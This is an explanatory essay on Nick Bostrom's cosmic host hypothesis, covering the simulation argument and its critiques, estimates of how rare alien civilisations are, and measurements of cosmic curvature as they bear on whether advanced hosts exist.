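# The Cosmic Host Hypothesis

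## What the cosmic host hypothesis says

The cosmic host hypothesis is a philosophical proposal that there are probably agents so powerful that their preferences and agreements dominate reality as a whole. It also makes a normative claim, that these preferences and agreements may amount to norms and that humans may have reason to respect them. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher best known for his work on the risks of advanced AI, coined the term in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (2022) and devoted a draft to the idea, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024).

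### The definition and the candidates

Bostrom defines the host, in nearly the same words in both drafts, as the "entity or set of entities whose preferences and concordats dominate at the largest scale". A concordat is a formal agreement. The largest scale is that of the cosmos, which Bostrom uses to mean everything that exists, including any universes beyond this one. His examples of possible hosts are galactic civilisations, simulators, superintelligences and one or more divine beings.

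A superintelligence is a mind that greatly outperforms humans at virtually every cognitive task. A technologically mature civilisation has most of the capabilities that physical law allows. Bostrom expects the natural members of a host to have superintelligent AI, efficient space travel, von Neumann probes (spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material they find) and enough computing power to run vast numbers of simulations of histories like humanity's. A simulator is an agent that runs such a simulation with conscious beings inside it, who would take their surroundings for the whole of physical reality. Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument is the best-known reason for thinking that humans might be living in a simulation.

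Some hosts could do things that no technology in this universe could do. Simulators, or civilisations in another part of a multiverse, might live under different physical laws. A supernatural host would presumably have similar powers by other means.

The superintelligences on the list include ones that humans may build. If humans built one powerful enough to count as a cosmic host, a host would exist even if there had been none before. Bostrom adds that people might then spend almost all of their lives in the presence of a host they had created.

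The definition is very wide. It does not require the host to be a single being, to be good, or to know that Earth exists. *God, the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation* (2024), a reply with religious sympathies, calls the host "God" and treats it as a natural being that would look miraculously powerful to humans. A strict materialist could accept the same definition and take the host to be distant civilisations with large computers.

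The members of a cosmic host do not have to agree. Bostrom allows for anything from a fully unified host to one whose members work against one another. Suppose that a million civilisations each rule a galaxy and want incompatible things. No one preference dominates the cosmos, but the civilisations dominate it as a group, in the sense that one or another of them causes whatever happens on a large scale. Bostrom does not discuss the difference between these two senses of "dominate", but his examples only make sense on the second, looser one. That reading makes the existence of a host easier to believe, but it also means that learning of a host's existence would tell us rather little.

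### Where the idea comes from

An earlier form of the idea appears in Stanisław Lem's story "The New Cosmogony", from his 1971 collection *A Perfect Vacuum*. The story takes the form of a Nobel lecture by an imaginary physicist, who claims that the oldest civilisations became powerful enough to alter the laws of physics, and that the laws scientists now observe are the outcome of a game these civilisations have been playing for billions of years. The players reach a stable order without communicating, and younger civilisations live under that order and mistake it for nature. The players determine what other beings can do, but the story, unlike the cosmic host hypothesis, hardly deals with what those beings ought to do.

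Bostrom introduces the cosmic host in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, a paper mostly about what morality is. He starts from how groups praise and punish, and identifies a society's moral norms with the rules that would describe its patterns of praise and blame if they were slightly idealised, for example by correcting people's plain errors of fact. Communities sit inside larger communities, each with its own norms. In sections 34 to 44, Bostrom asks what might stand at the top, and describes the host as whoever sets the norms for the cosmos. These sections already outline most of the later argument: ways the host's members could coordinate, reasons for humans to pay attention, guesses about what the norms would contain, and a brief suggestion that humans might build AI to comply with them.

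The 2024 draft reverses this order. Bostrom begins with whether a host exists, works towards norms, and then spends about half of the text on superintelligence. He also opens with a stronger claim, writing that there "probably is" a host, whereas in 2022 he wrote only of what "might" stand at the highest level.

Both texts are outlines. The 2022 draft (version 0.9) is a series of numbered claims, and the 2024 draft (version 0.5) is a set of nested bullet points, many of them a single sentence long. Mindplex's *Nick Bostrom on superintelligent AI and the cosmic host* compared the 2024 draft to a synopsis for an unwritten paper or book. No such paper or book seems to have followed. Bostrom listed both drafts as working papers in his July 2025 CV, and in August 2026 his website still carried the 2024 draft with no sign of a newer version. He states in the 2024 draft that he has not tried to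 cover every consideration relevant to an overall judgement.

Bostrom often gives a claim and an analogy without the argument that connects them. Readers have to supply that argument, so a critic may attack a version of the hypothesis that Bostrom would not defend.

### Five claims that are easy to run together

The statement "there is probably a cosmic host, and we should respect its norms" contains at least five claims, though it can sound like one.

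1. A host exists.
2. The host cares about what happens in places that it does not directly control.
3. The host can influence those places anyway.
4. The members of the host share norms.
5. Those norms give outsiders such as humans reasons to act, and the outsiders can find out roughly what the norms are.

Bostrom makes these claims in separate, successive sections and hedges them differently. He calls only the first, that a cosmic host exists, probable. He writes that the second, third and fourth "may" or "might" be true. The fifth is conditional, saying that humans would have reason to respect cosmic norms if there are any.

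A person could accept only the first claim. For example, an infinite universe might contain countless advanced civilisations, each absorbed in projects within its own reach. On the loose reading of the definition, they would make up a host even if none of them had any wishes about Earth.

In the second claim, a host may lack "control" of a place because it is too far away, or because it chooses not to interfere in a place it could easily reach. A simulator might have a purpose for its simulation that interference would spoil, and some theologians hold that God does not intervene, in order to leave room for free will. Bostrom compares this to parents who hope their child will take over the family farm. They could legally inject the child with a serum that guaranteed it, but they decline out of respect for the child's autonomy, while still hoping the child will choose to take it over.

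A host might care how humans behave because it wants them to flourish, but it could also care without having any affection for them. For example, a civilisation A might want humans to behave in a certain way because a second civilisation, B, forms expectations about human behaviour and treats A's interests better or worse as a result.

A host may care a great deal about what happens in a distant place and still be unable to affect it, just as people can't help the inhabitants of a galaxy that no signal from Earth will ever reach. Bostrom thinks the host could still influence the distant inhabitants if they also care about places it does control. The host could base its conduct in those places on how it expects the inhabitants to act, and they could take this into account when deciding what to do. This works only if the inhabitants think about the host. Bostrom concedes that cosmic norms may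 have very little influence on Earth at present, partly because humans often lack both the motivation to follow them and the knowledge of what they require.

Members of the host could also influence a young civilisation without sharing norms. For example, one member might reward it for expanding while another punishes it. Norms could also apply only among the members. A social club may have a strict dress code, but a passer-by has no reason to follow it. The fifth claim has a second half because the passer-by may also have no way of learning the rules.

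### Two kinds of reason

The fifth claim also covers two kinds of reason, prudential and moral, and Bostrom thinks cosmic norms could supply both. A prudential reason rests on a person's own interests or goals, while a moral reason holds whether or not acting on it serves those interests. For example, avoiding a lawsuit is a prudential reason to repay a loan, but a borrower whose lender has forgotten the debt still has a moral reason to repay it.

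Prudential and moral reasons depend on different claims. Prudential reasons exist only if the host cares about human conduct and can affect something that humans value. They do not require shared norms. A single simulator who would switch off a cruel civilisation gives that civilisation a strong prudential reason to avoid cruelty, even if no other simulator agrees. Some moral reasons would hold even if the host took no interest in Earth and could do nothing to it. Bostrom suggests, for example, that the host's members may be better judges of moral truth than humans are. If so, humans would have some reason to defer to their opinions, provided that humans could work out what those opinions were.

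The full hypothesis requires all five claims to be true. Suppose someone is 90% confident in the first claim and gives each of the other four a 70% chance, given the ones before it. The chance that all five are true is 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 22%. These figures are only illustrative, as Bostrom attaches no numbers to the claims. The chance that humans have *some* reason to take a host into account would be higher, because the shortcuts just described don't require every claim, but it could still be well below the chance that a host exists.

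### The assumption ladder

A March 2026 commentary divides the 2024 argument differently, into an "assumption ladder" in which each rung depends on those below it. The lowest rung is the assumption that some version of rationality is a sound basis for thinking about superintelligences and alien civilisations (rationality). The next is that at least some of these agents can coordinate on a large scale (coordination). Above that are the assumptions that the agents have stable wishes about the cosmos at large (preferences), that some of those wishes bind humans morally or would be prudent for humans to follow (normativity), and that a superintelligence could find out what the wishes are (discoverability).

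The two lists overlap a good deal, but the ladder has no rung for the host's existence or its influence over distant places. It puts coordination below preferences, which suits a host made up of many civilisations but not a solitary god or a lone simulator, who can have preferences about everything and has nobody to coordinate with. The ladder also treats discoverability as a matter for superintelligence. The fifth claim requires more, since humans can't act on cosmic norms now without at least a rough idea of what they are. In 2022, Bostrom thought people could make some reasonable guesses.

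The most basic assumption, that the members of the host are rational, is the main addition to what Bostrom says. He never states it, but he writes of their preferences, and of agents who model one another's choices and adjust their own to match, which is hard to make sense of without assuming something like rationality. The assumption is open to question. Many animals on Earth do very well on simple rules of thumb that fit their surroundings, and an alien intelligence might work in a similar way, without anything a human would recognise as a settled aim.

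This weakens some claims more than others. The first claim needs only modest rationality, meaning the ability to pursue some goals consistently over long periods. A civilisation that sends probes across galaxies or simulates whole histories must have that ability. Coordination between agents who never meet requires far more. Each agent has to form an accurate picture of how the others reason, expect them to do the same, and let its own conduct depend on the result. A civilisation could be superb at engineering and have no inclination to do any of this.

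## The simulation argument as a reason to believe in simulators

When Bostrom lists the ways in which a cosmic host might exist, he begins with the simulation hypothesis, the idea that humans live inside a computer simulation. If they do, at least one simulator exists. His reason for taking the idea seriously is an argument he published in 2003, in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* There he tried to show that at least one of three statements is true:

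1. Extinction: almost all civilisations at humanity's level die out before they reach technological maturity.
2. Disinterest: almost no technologically mature civilisations want to run simulations of their ancestors.
3. Simulation: almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

Bostrom left open which of the three propositions is true, though people often take him to have argued that we live in a simulation. Someone who thinks that civilisations nearly always destroy themselves can accept his whole argument and still believe in an ordinary physical world.

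An ancestor simulation re-creates a civilisation's history, or a variation on it, and models the inhabitants' brains in enough detail to make them conscious. Bostrom assumes this is possible. If only living tissue can be conscious, the three statements could all be false. Most critics grant the assumption, but it is a substantial one. Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, gives only about a 60% chance that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible, even if nothing halts technological progress over the next century.

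### From counting people to a probability

Let P be the fraction of civilisations at humanity's level that reach maturity, I the fraction of mature civilisations that run ancestor simulations, and N the average number of simulations that each of those runs. For every history that takes place outside a computer, there are then P × I × N simulated histories on average. If all histories contain about the same number of people, the simulated fraction of everyone with human-type experiences is:

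f = PIN / (PIN + 1)

Suppose one civilisation in a hundred matures and one in a hundred of those runs simulations, so P and I are both 0.01. If N is 1,000,000, then PIN is 100 and f is 100/101, or about 99%. If N is 10,000, PIN is 1 and half of all people live in simulations. If N is 1,000, PIN is 0.1 and f is about 9%.

Bostrom thinks N would be far larger than that. *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) repeats his original estimate that a mature civilisation, after turning one planet's resources into computers, could simulate the entire mental history of humankind in one second with less than a millionth of its processing power. At that rate, it would run more than 10,000 such simulations in three hours. Since N is so large, f can stay low only if P is extremely close to zero (extinction) or I is (disinterest).

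The formula gives only the fraction of people who live in simulations. To draw a conclusion about any particular person, Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle. If a fraction x of people with human-type experiences live in simulations, and you have no information about whether your own experiences are more likely to occur inside one or outside, your confidence that you live in a simulation should be x. He compares this to learning that 60% of people carry a certain stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects. With no other information, you should be 60% confident that you carry it.

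Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, calculates that the simulation argument requires someone who is 70% confident that either extinction or disinterest is true to assign a probability of roughly 30% or more to living in a simulation. Harris reports in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that Bostrom once gave a figure on the order of 20%.

### The flaw in the formula

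The formula works only if civilisations that run simulations have about as many people in their early histories as civilisations that don't. Bostrom overlooked this in 2003. For example, a cosmos might contain two civilisations. One has a trillion inhabitants over its lifetime and dies out before reaching maturity. The other reaches maturity after only a billion people have lived, and then simulates its early history ten times. Here P is 0.5, I is 1 and N is 10, so the formula gives 83% as the share of people in simulations. In fact only 10 billion of the 1,011 billion people, about 1%, live in simulations. Bostrom and Kulczycki show that with suitable numbers all three of Bostrom's statements could be false at once.

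They offer two repairs. The first is to assume that civilisations that run simulations and those that don't do not differ in population by an astronomical factor, such as a million. About 100 billion humans have been born so far. If that is typical of civilisations that go on to run simulations, those that don't would need to average more than 100 million billion people each for the argument to fail. Even with 20 billion people alive at any time, reaching that total would take about 100 million years, and a species would probably mature or die out well before then.

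The other repair compares only people at the same point in history. Bostrom and Kulczycki rank everyone by how close their birth was to the invention of the first processor that ran at one megahertz. Each history that reaches that invention and has enough births contains exactly one person whose rank is one billion. A civilisation that survives for 100 million years before dying out still has only one such person, so its huge population gives it no extra weight. If most histories take place in simulations, most people with that rank live in simulations.

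In a draft that restates both repairs in formal logic, Wehr (2017) claims that each still contains serious errors. He corrects them but argues that the corrected arguments are much less impressive than they first seemed, partly because the original wording relied on vague terms for large and small quantities. Both repairs also assume that the number of people is finite. In an infinite universe, infinitely many people could live inside simulations and infinitely many outside. The fraction who live in simulations would then be undefined without a measure, which is a weighting of how much each part of reality counts.

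### Kipping's calculation

Elon Musk has put the odds that we live in base reality, meaning the world that nobody is simulating, at one in a billion. David Kipping, an astronomer, thinks people get such figures by assuming that simulated worlds exist and then counting them. In *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020), he instead merges extinction and disinterest into one hypothesis, that nobody ever runs conscious simulations, and gives it a probability of 50%. He gives the other 50% to the hypothesis that somebody does.

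The fact that we exist does not favour either hypothesis, in Kipping's view, because each implies that there is a reality for someone to live in. If nobody runs simulations, we are certainly in base reality. If there are S simulated realities and one base reality, the chance that we are in the base one is 1/(S + 1). The overall chance of being in base reality is therefore:

½ + 1 / (2(S + 1))

With nine simulated realities, the chance that we don't live in a simulation is 55%, and with a million it is just above 50%. The chance that we do live in one stays below 50% however many simulations there are.

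Kipping also considers that humans have not yet run any simulations of this kind, but this hardly changes the answer. If each civilisation that runs simulations runs ten, the chance that we are in base reality is about 53%.

Kipping shows that a large number of simulations cannot by itself make it nearly certain that we live in one. But his ceiling of 50% is the probability he started with. Someone who began 90% confident that civilisations run simulations would finish just under 90%, and someone who divided their confidence evenly between Bostrom's three statements would finish just under a third. Kipping suggests that the starting probability should perhaps be below 50%, because the simulation hypothesis is more complex. A supporter of the Self-Indication Assumption, which favours hypotheses that imply more observers, would raise it. None of this conflicts with Bostrom's 2003 conclusion,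 since he never ruled out that civilisations go extinct first or have no interest in running simulations.

In Kipping's model, if humans began running conscious simulations, that would refute the hypothesis that nobody ever does, and it would become almost certain that we are in a simulation ourselves. Thomas urges caution about this inference in *Simulation expectation*. One reason is that a simulation inside a simulation uses up the outer simulator's computing power. If simulators usually prevented this, our success in running simulations would be some evidence that nobody was simulating us.

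### Are we entitled to be indifferent?

Philosophers have objected more to the indifference principle than to the arithmetic. Weatherson (2003), in *Are You a Sim?*, shows that the principle leads to contradictions if it covers every property that people are unsure they have. Suppose that last night you stubbed your toe while rocking in a chair, drinking beer, watching baseball and listening to a bootleg recording. Weatherson coins "suman" for anyone who is either a human who has had an experience like that or a simulated person who hasn't. Since hardly anyone has had such an experience, the sumans are very nearly the same group as the simulated people. If over 90% of people are simulated, well over 85% are sumans.

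You don't know whether you live in a simulation, so you don't know whether you are a suman either. If you applied the principle to both questions, you would have to be at least 90% confident that you live in a simulation and at least 85% confident that you are a suman. You would then have to be at least 75% confident that both are true. But both are true only of people who did not have last night's experience, which you remember having.

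A natural response is to apply the principle only before you take your own experiences into account. Birch notes that Bostrom accepts this restriction. But then his argument also requires that nothing in your evidence bears on whether you live in a simulation, and Weatherson sees no good reason to believe that. On some theories of evidence, a person who sees a dagger has different evidence from a person who hallucinates one, even if neither could tell the difference. By the same reasoning, a human who sees a real hand has evidence that no simulated person has.

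In *The simulation argument*, Bostrom (2005) replied to Weatherson's points about the theory of evidence and artificial predicates. Thomas also tentatively answers the point about evidence. The weakness of Weatherson's position is that a simulated person would reason in the same way and be wrong. If 99% of the people who insist that their hands are real are mistaken, it is odd for any one of them to be confident. Defenders of these theories of evidence will answer that the other 1% do have better evidence, whether or not they can prove it. Weatherson concludes only that it is not irrational for people to believe they are human, not that they ought to believe it.

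Birch objects that Bostrom's scepticism is selective. To show that N could be enormous, Bostrom relies on our knowledge of the physical limits of computers. But to apply the indifference principle, he has to assume that we have no good evidence even for something as ordinary as having physical hands. If we lacked that evidence, it is hard to see how we could know what a planet-sized computer could do.

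Bostrom could respond by giving up the evidence about computers and arguing that either we live in a simulation, or our physics is reliable and the original argument works. Birch thinks the conclusion would then no longer follow, and he illustrates this by altering the DNA example. Suppose you hear that 60% of people carry the DNA, but also that only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. You can no longer treat 60% as your own chance of being a carrier, because if you are a carrier, the figure you heard may be wrong.

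### A better version of the argument

Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, takes this problem further and then offers a way round it. If a future world government permits simulations only of squid people with tentacles, almost everyone who ever lives will be a simulated squid person. But you have arms, so on this picture you are not one of them. Carlsmith argues that realistic ancestor simulations differ from the squid case only in degree. Future historians will get many details wrong, including which books are on your shelf. If your picture of the world is correct, none of the simulated people in your future sees exactly the books that you see, so you can tell from your shelf that you are not one of them.

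That seems too easy, and Carlsmith agrees. He thinks the real force of the argument comes from what it would have been reasonable to believe before looking at the shelf. Suppose that before you were born, somebody told you that the world contained one original history and nine simulated ones, and showed you a photograph of a bookshelf. Nothing about the books would suggest which history they belonged to. You should have given each history a 10% chance, and seeing the shelf in person later gives you no reason to change that. So you should be no more than 10% confident that you live in the original history. With a million simulations, you should be almost certain that you live in a simulation.

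This makes the selective scepticism look less arbitrary. You keep the general outline of the world, with its many simulations, and doubt only your place in it, because the details of your life would fit any of the places equally well. But it is hard to decide which possible worlds have the same outline. Even the squid case shares an outline with a world where some other species simulates humans and misleads them about what they will later simulate, so the argument would still apply to us if we banned simulating humans. If the outline can be that abstract, it is not clear how much more abstract we may make it.

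Similar puzzles arise elsewhere in probability. If a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, the chance that a given cube has sides under six inches seems to be one half. Going by volume, the chance seems to be one eighth, because such a cube has a volume of less than an eighth of a cubic foot. Carlsmith remains wary of his own improved version because of such puzzles. He also points out that a person who starts to doubt their evidence could doubt other things, such as the estimates of future computing power.

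The simulation argument is weaker than a proof but stronger than the sceptical question of how you know you are not dreaming. Someone who expects civilisations to survive and run many realistic simulations will struggle to explain why they are so sure of not living in one. How hard this is depends on how firmly they hold those expectations, and on judgements about similar worlds that nobody has made precise.

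### Objections from physics

Two objections from 2025 are more direct, since each would rule out a simulation of our universe whichever account of indifference is right. The astrophysicist Franco Vazza used the known link between information and energy to calculate how much energy a simulation would need. He considered the whole visible universe, the Earth alone, and a coarser Earth with just enough detail to match observations of high-energy neutrinos. In each case, the simulation would need far more energy than any civilisation could supply in a universe with physics like ours.

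Vazza's figures are for a simulator that computes a planet. Bostrom's simulators model brains, and need to compute the surroundings only well enough that the inhabitants notice nothing odd. Kipping made this point about an earlier physical objection. A simulator could fill in each part of the world as someone looked at it, and fake the observations of a quantum system without modelling the system. On this view, a neutrino detector needs to show a believable reading only when a physicist checks it. This might be harder than it sounds, because the readings have to agree across many laboratories and years. But Vazza's totals do not show that it is impossible.

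The other common reply is that the simulators may live under different physical laws. Kipping gives this reply too, and Vazza accepts that a universe with very different properties could simulate ours. This reply protects the simulation *hypothesis* from almost any finding in physics, but it undermines the simulation *argument*. Bostrom infers that N is large from physics as we observe it. If the simulators' physics could be completely different, then for all we know simulating one person takes a computer the size of a galaxy, as Birch points out, and there may be very few simulated people.

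Birch argues that the computers we see don't set a minimum for the power of a simulator's machine. Even if that machine must be as powerful as any machine it simulates, simulators don't have to build a working supercomputer inside the simulation. They only have to give someone the experience of reading about one. Simulated people could safely conclude only that at least one civilisation was able to run at least one simulation. The reply that simulators can cut corners is therefore much more useful to Bostrom than the reply about different laws, because it lets him keep the evidence his argument needs.

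Mir Faizal and his co-authors argued, also in 2025, that no computer could simulate the universe, however powerful it was. They started from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that if a computer could list a set of axioms, and the axioms are consistent and rich enough for arithmetic, some true statements cannot be proved from them. They concluded that a complete account of physical reality must include something no algorithm can capture, and that the universe therefore cannot be a simulation, since simulations run on algorithms. The theorem is mathematical, so placing the simulators in a universe with different physical laws would not obviously defeat the argument.

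The best reply is that running a world is different from proving everything that is true of it. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules, runs on any laptop. Yet no algorithm can work out, for every starting pattern, whether the pattern will eventually die out. The laptop can run the game without answering that question because it only has to compute the next step. The existence of unprovable truths therefore does not rule out a simulation. To do that, Faizal and his colleagues would need to show that some physical event depends on a quantity that no computer can calculate, or even approximate closely enough to fool an observer.

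### Whether a simulator would be a host

Even if we live in a simulation, Bostrom's 2024 draft infers the existence of a cosmic host directly from that of a simulator, and this step needs more support than he gives it. A simulator controls one simulation, which may be a tiny part of the cosmos, just as an aquarium owner controls almost everything about the fish's world but may have no influence beyond the living room.

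The gap is wider still because simulations take little computation. Bostrom's argument depends on this, since N would otherwise be too small. But if one planet's computers can run a human history in a second, a simulator needs very little power by cosmic standards. A civilisation that never left its home planet could produce millions of worlds like ours without affecting its neighbours.

Simulators may themselves be simulated. In Kipping's model, each simulated civilisation has some chance of running simulations. Suppose that every civilisation that runs simulations runs 100, that one simulated civilisation in ten does so, and that the process stops after three rounds. The civilisation in base reality runs 100 simulations, those produce another 1,000, and those produce another 10,000. Fewer than 1% of the simulated worlds have a simulator in base reality. The simulators of the rest are themselves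 simulated. The civilisation in base reality supplies the computing power for all 11,100 worlds and could end them all by switching off its computers, but it might not know that most of them exist.

A simulator's motives matter as well, because an entity with no preferences cannot be part of a host. Saad discusses simulations that people might run for research, entertainment or profit. In some of his scenarios, people create conscious minds without realising it. He gives about a 40% chance that humans will do this on a large scale if conscious simulations become feasible. A simulator of that kind would have no wishes about how its creations should live, because it would not know it had created anyone. Other simulators might have lost interest in a program they left running, or died out while it continued. A hobbyist might care a lot about the simulation and still be unimportant in the world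 outside it.

*Our Reality*, a 2025 forum post, describes a simulator with much greater reach, a superintelligence that is spreading through its own cosmos. It runs many simulations of civilisations like ours to find out what kinds of superintelligence they tend to build. It saves computing power by faking most of the distant universe, and perhaps many of the people. This simulator could well be a member of a cosmic host, since it controls a growing share of its universe. But it wants accurate results from its simulations, and may have no preference about how the simulated humans behave.

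In a 2011 exchange that Schwitzgebel published in *Bostrom's Response to My Discussion of the Simulation Argument*, Bostrom wrote that drawing further practical lessons from the simulation hypothesis would mean thinking about why advanced civilisations might create simulations. He thought people should be diffident about their ability to work this out, but not necessarily despair.

One argument in Bostrom's favour is that a randomly chosen simulated person is more likely to live under a simulator that runs many simulations than under one that runs few. If a thousand hobbyists ran one simulation each and a single large civilisation ran a million, about 99.9% of the simulations would belong to the civilisation. So if we live in a simulation, our simulator probably has a lot of computing power compared with other simulators, and is less likely to be a lone hobbyist with a single machine. This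 doesn't rule out a civilisation with a billion hobbyists, each acting without the others' knowledge, and it doesn't show that the biggest users of computers are also the powers that shape the cosmos.

To get from a simulator to a host, Bostrom would also need to assume that technologically mature agents control a large part of reality, and that our simulator is one of those agents or acts on their behalf. The weaker claim that some host exists needs only the first assumption. The existence of a simulator would show that at least one civilisation became advanced enough to run conscious simulations, and if one did, others may have too. Together they might dominate the cosmos even if our own simulator had little influence. But in that case, we could learn nothing about the host's wishes by guessing why our simulation was made.

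The host hypothesis could also survive if nobody is simulating us. Mature civilisations may be common and powerful if the reason for the absence of simulations is that they lose interest in running them. *The Simulation Argument* (Bostrom, 2009) describes this alternative as a strong convergence among nearly all such civilisations. If the convergence came from a shared moral objection, it would be an example of a norm that almost every advanced civilisation follows. Extinction would be worse for the hypothesis, because it would make mature civilisations very rare. How much that matters depends on the size of the universe. If only one civilisation in a billion survives, a single galaxy may well contain none, but an infinite universe could still contain infinitely many.

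## Large universes and multiverses as a reason to believe in other advanced civilisations

A large enough universe will contain advanced civilisations even if any given star has only a minute chance of producing one. This is Bostrom's second route to a cosmic host, and it would work even if nobody ever ran a simulation. Suppose that n sites, such as stars with planets, each have the same small probability p of producing a technologically mature civilisation, and that what happens at one site has no effect on the others. The chance that every site fails is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is almost exactly exp(−np) when p is small. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

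1 − exp(−np)

The observable universe, the part from which light has had time to reach us, contains about 10²² stars. If the probability p that a given star gives rise to a mature civilisation is 10⁻²⁴, the expected number of civilisations is 0.01, and the chance of at least one is about 1%. In a universe with a million times as many stars, the expected number is 10,000, and at least one civilisation is almost certain. With infinitely many stars, the chance is 1 for any fixed p above zero. But if p fell to zero beyond some distance, because the stars ran out or the laws of physics changed, the space beyond that distance would not raise the chance.

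Human existence shows that the laws of physics permit intelligent life, so p is probably above zero around here. It is a poor guide to how far above, since anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where life succeeded. (Supporters of the Self-Indication Assumption would disagree, and take our existence as evidence for a larger p.)

Uncertainty about p also changes the calculation. Someone who gives even odds to p being 10⁻²⁰ or 10⁻³⁰ should put the probability of a civilisation somewhere in the observable universe at about 50%, because there is almost surely none if p is 10⁻³⁰. Putting the average p of 5 × 10⁻²¹ into the formula would wrongly make a civilisation look certain. A universe a million times larger would raise the 50% only to about 50.5%. So the size of universe the argument needs depends on the smallest value of p that a person takes seriously.

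### How rare advanced civilisations might be

The physicist Enrico Fermi is supposed to have asked in 1950 where all the aliens were. With so many stars, even cautious estimates seemed to imply a crowded galaxy. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that the puzzle comes from using average values for very uncertain quantities. In their toy example, the chance of a civilisation arising at a star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2. Setting each factor to its average of 0.1 gives one civilisation per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion, so an empty galaxy looks impossible. But when each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy turns out empty more than a fifth of the time, because a few low values make the product tiny.

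Sandberg, Drexler and Ord then used ranges that reflect the scientific literature. The range for the origin of life spans many tens of orders of magnitude. After accounting for our failure to detect any aliens, they put the chance that we are alone at between 53% and 99.6% for our galaxy, and between 39% and 85% for the observable universe.

Some biologists and physicists think the history of life on Earth can narrow this down. The physicist Brandon Carter suggested in 1983 that intelligence may require several "hard steps", each of which would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. A burglar with one hour to open five locks, each of which takes ten hours on average, will nearly always fail. When he does succeed, the locks open at roughly even intervals, and the last one opens with about ten minutes left. Earth formed about 4.5 billion years ago and may stay habitable for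 roughly another billion, so humans also arrived fairly late in the available time, as expected if there were four or five hard steps.

The pattern would look almost the same if each lock took 10,000 hours, so we can learn very little from the timing about how hard the steps are. If n steps each take τ on average, the chance of finishing all of them within a time T is roughly (T/τ)ⁿ/n!. For five steps, raising τ from 10T to 10,000T lowers the chance by a factor of 10¹⁵.

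Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put this reasoning into a statistical model in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), using the dates of transitions such as the origin of life, the first complex cells and the appearance of intelligence. Starting from deliberately uninformative assumptions about how hard each transition was, they found that the expected transition times probably exceed the lifetime of the Earth, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. They acknowledge that the conclusion would fail if something other than rare luck explained why the transitions took billions of years.

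Daniel Mills and three co-authors offer such an explanation in *A Reassessment of the "Hard-Steps" Model for the Evolution of Intelligent Life* (2025). They suggest that humans may have appeared late because the Earth itself changed slowly. Animals need oxygen, for example, and the atmosphere held too little of it for most of the planet's history. Once conditions allowed a transition, it may have happened without much luck. Complex cells seem to have evolved only once, but this is weaker evidence of difficulty than it looks, because other lineages may have made the same transition and died out, or the first to succeed may have crowded out later attempts. If they are right, one argument for a tiny p disappears, but p could still be tiny, because nobody knows how hard it is for life to start, and a planet might also need unusual luck to go through the right changes in the right order.

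*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), by Robin Hanson and three co-authors, tries to explain why humans appeared so early in the universe's history. Small stars burn for trillions of years, so if intelligence takes several unlikely steps to evolve and the planets of such stars stay habitable, most advanced life should appear long after today. The paper suggests that we are early because some civilisations expand quickly and fill the space in which later ones would have arisen. From the timing of life on Earth and the absence of visible aliens, it estimates that expanding civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, and that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. We would not see them yet because they spread at a large fraction of the speed of light, so the light from their borders reaches us only a little before they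 do.

These estimates assume the hard steps that Mills and his colleagues question, and that some civilisations want to expand. If correct, they would support a stronger claim than Bostrom makes. He writes that it is "very far from certain" that the observable universe contains other civilisations, and arguably not even likely. His argument therefore depends mostly on how much lies beyond the observable universe.

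### Curvature

Bostrom states that the universe is infinite if it is either flat or open, and also homogeneous and simply connected. The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees in flat space, less in open space, and more in closed space, as on the surface of a globe. Homogeneous space is much the same everywhere on large scales, and space is simply connected if every loop in it can shrink to a point.

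Astronomers describe curvature with a number, Ω_k, which is zero for flat space, positive for open space and negative for closed space. One of the best measurements, from *The Atacama Cosmology Telescope* (2025), combines maps of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe, with the positions of galaxies. It gives a value of 0.0019 ± 0.0015, which is consistent with flat space. At 95% confidence, the radius of curvature is more than 343 billion light-years if space is closed and more than 215 billion if it is open.

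Even the smallest closed universe within that limit would have about 2,000 times the volume of the observable universe, assuming the simplest shape. If p is 10⁻²⁴, this would raise the chance of a civilisation from 1% to near certainty. If p is 10⁻³⁰, the chance would still be only about one in 50,000.

Measurements of the universe's curvature have fallen on both sides of zero. Taken alone, the Planck satellite data released in 2018 favoured a closed universe at more than 3 sigma. A 2-sigma departure arises by chance about one time in twenty, and physicists usually want 5 sigma before they claim a discovery. The Planck signal was closely tied to an unexplained oddity in the same data and shrank in a later release. More recent analyses, which use galaxy distances from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona, lean mildly towards an open universe, as *Stress-testing the spatially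 flat Universe* (2026) notes. *SPT-3G D1* (2025), from the South Pole Telescope, favours an open universe at 2.5 sigma when it combines DESI's distances with microwave data from three experiments. *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) gives about 2.4 sigma, but under 2 with a different treatment of the microwave data.

This lean may not be caused by curvature. *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) reports that if dark energy, which accelerates the expansion of the universe, has constant density, there is a 98.6% probability that space is open rather than closed. If dark energy can change over time, the departure from flatness drops below 1 sigma, and the paper finds no robust case for an open or a closed universe.

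More precise instruments would not settle whether the universe is infinite, because every measurement has some error and a closed universe could always be too large to distinguish from a flat one. *How flat can you get?* (Vardanyan, Trotta and Silk, 2009) calculates that the geometry is unknowable if Ω_k is within about 10⁻⁴ of zero, because random ripples in the density of matter also bend space slightly. A closed universe with a radius of 1.5 trillion light-years would fall within that range.

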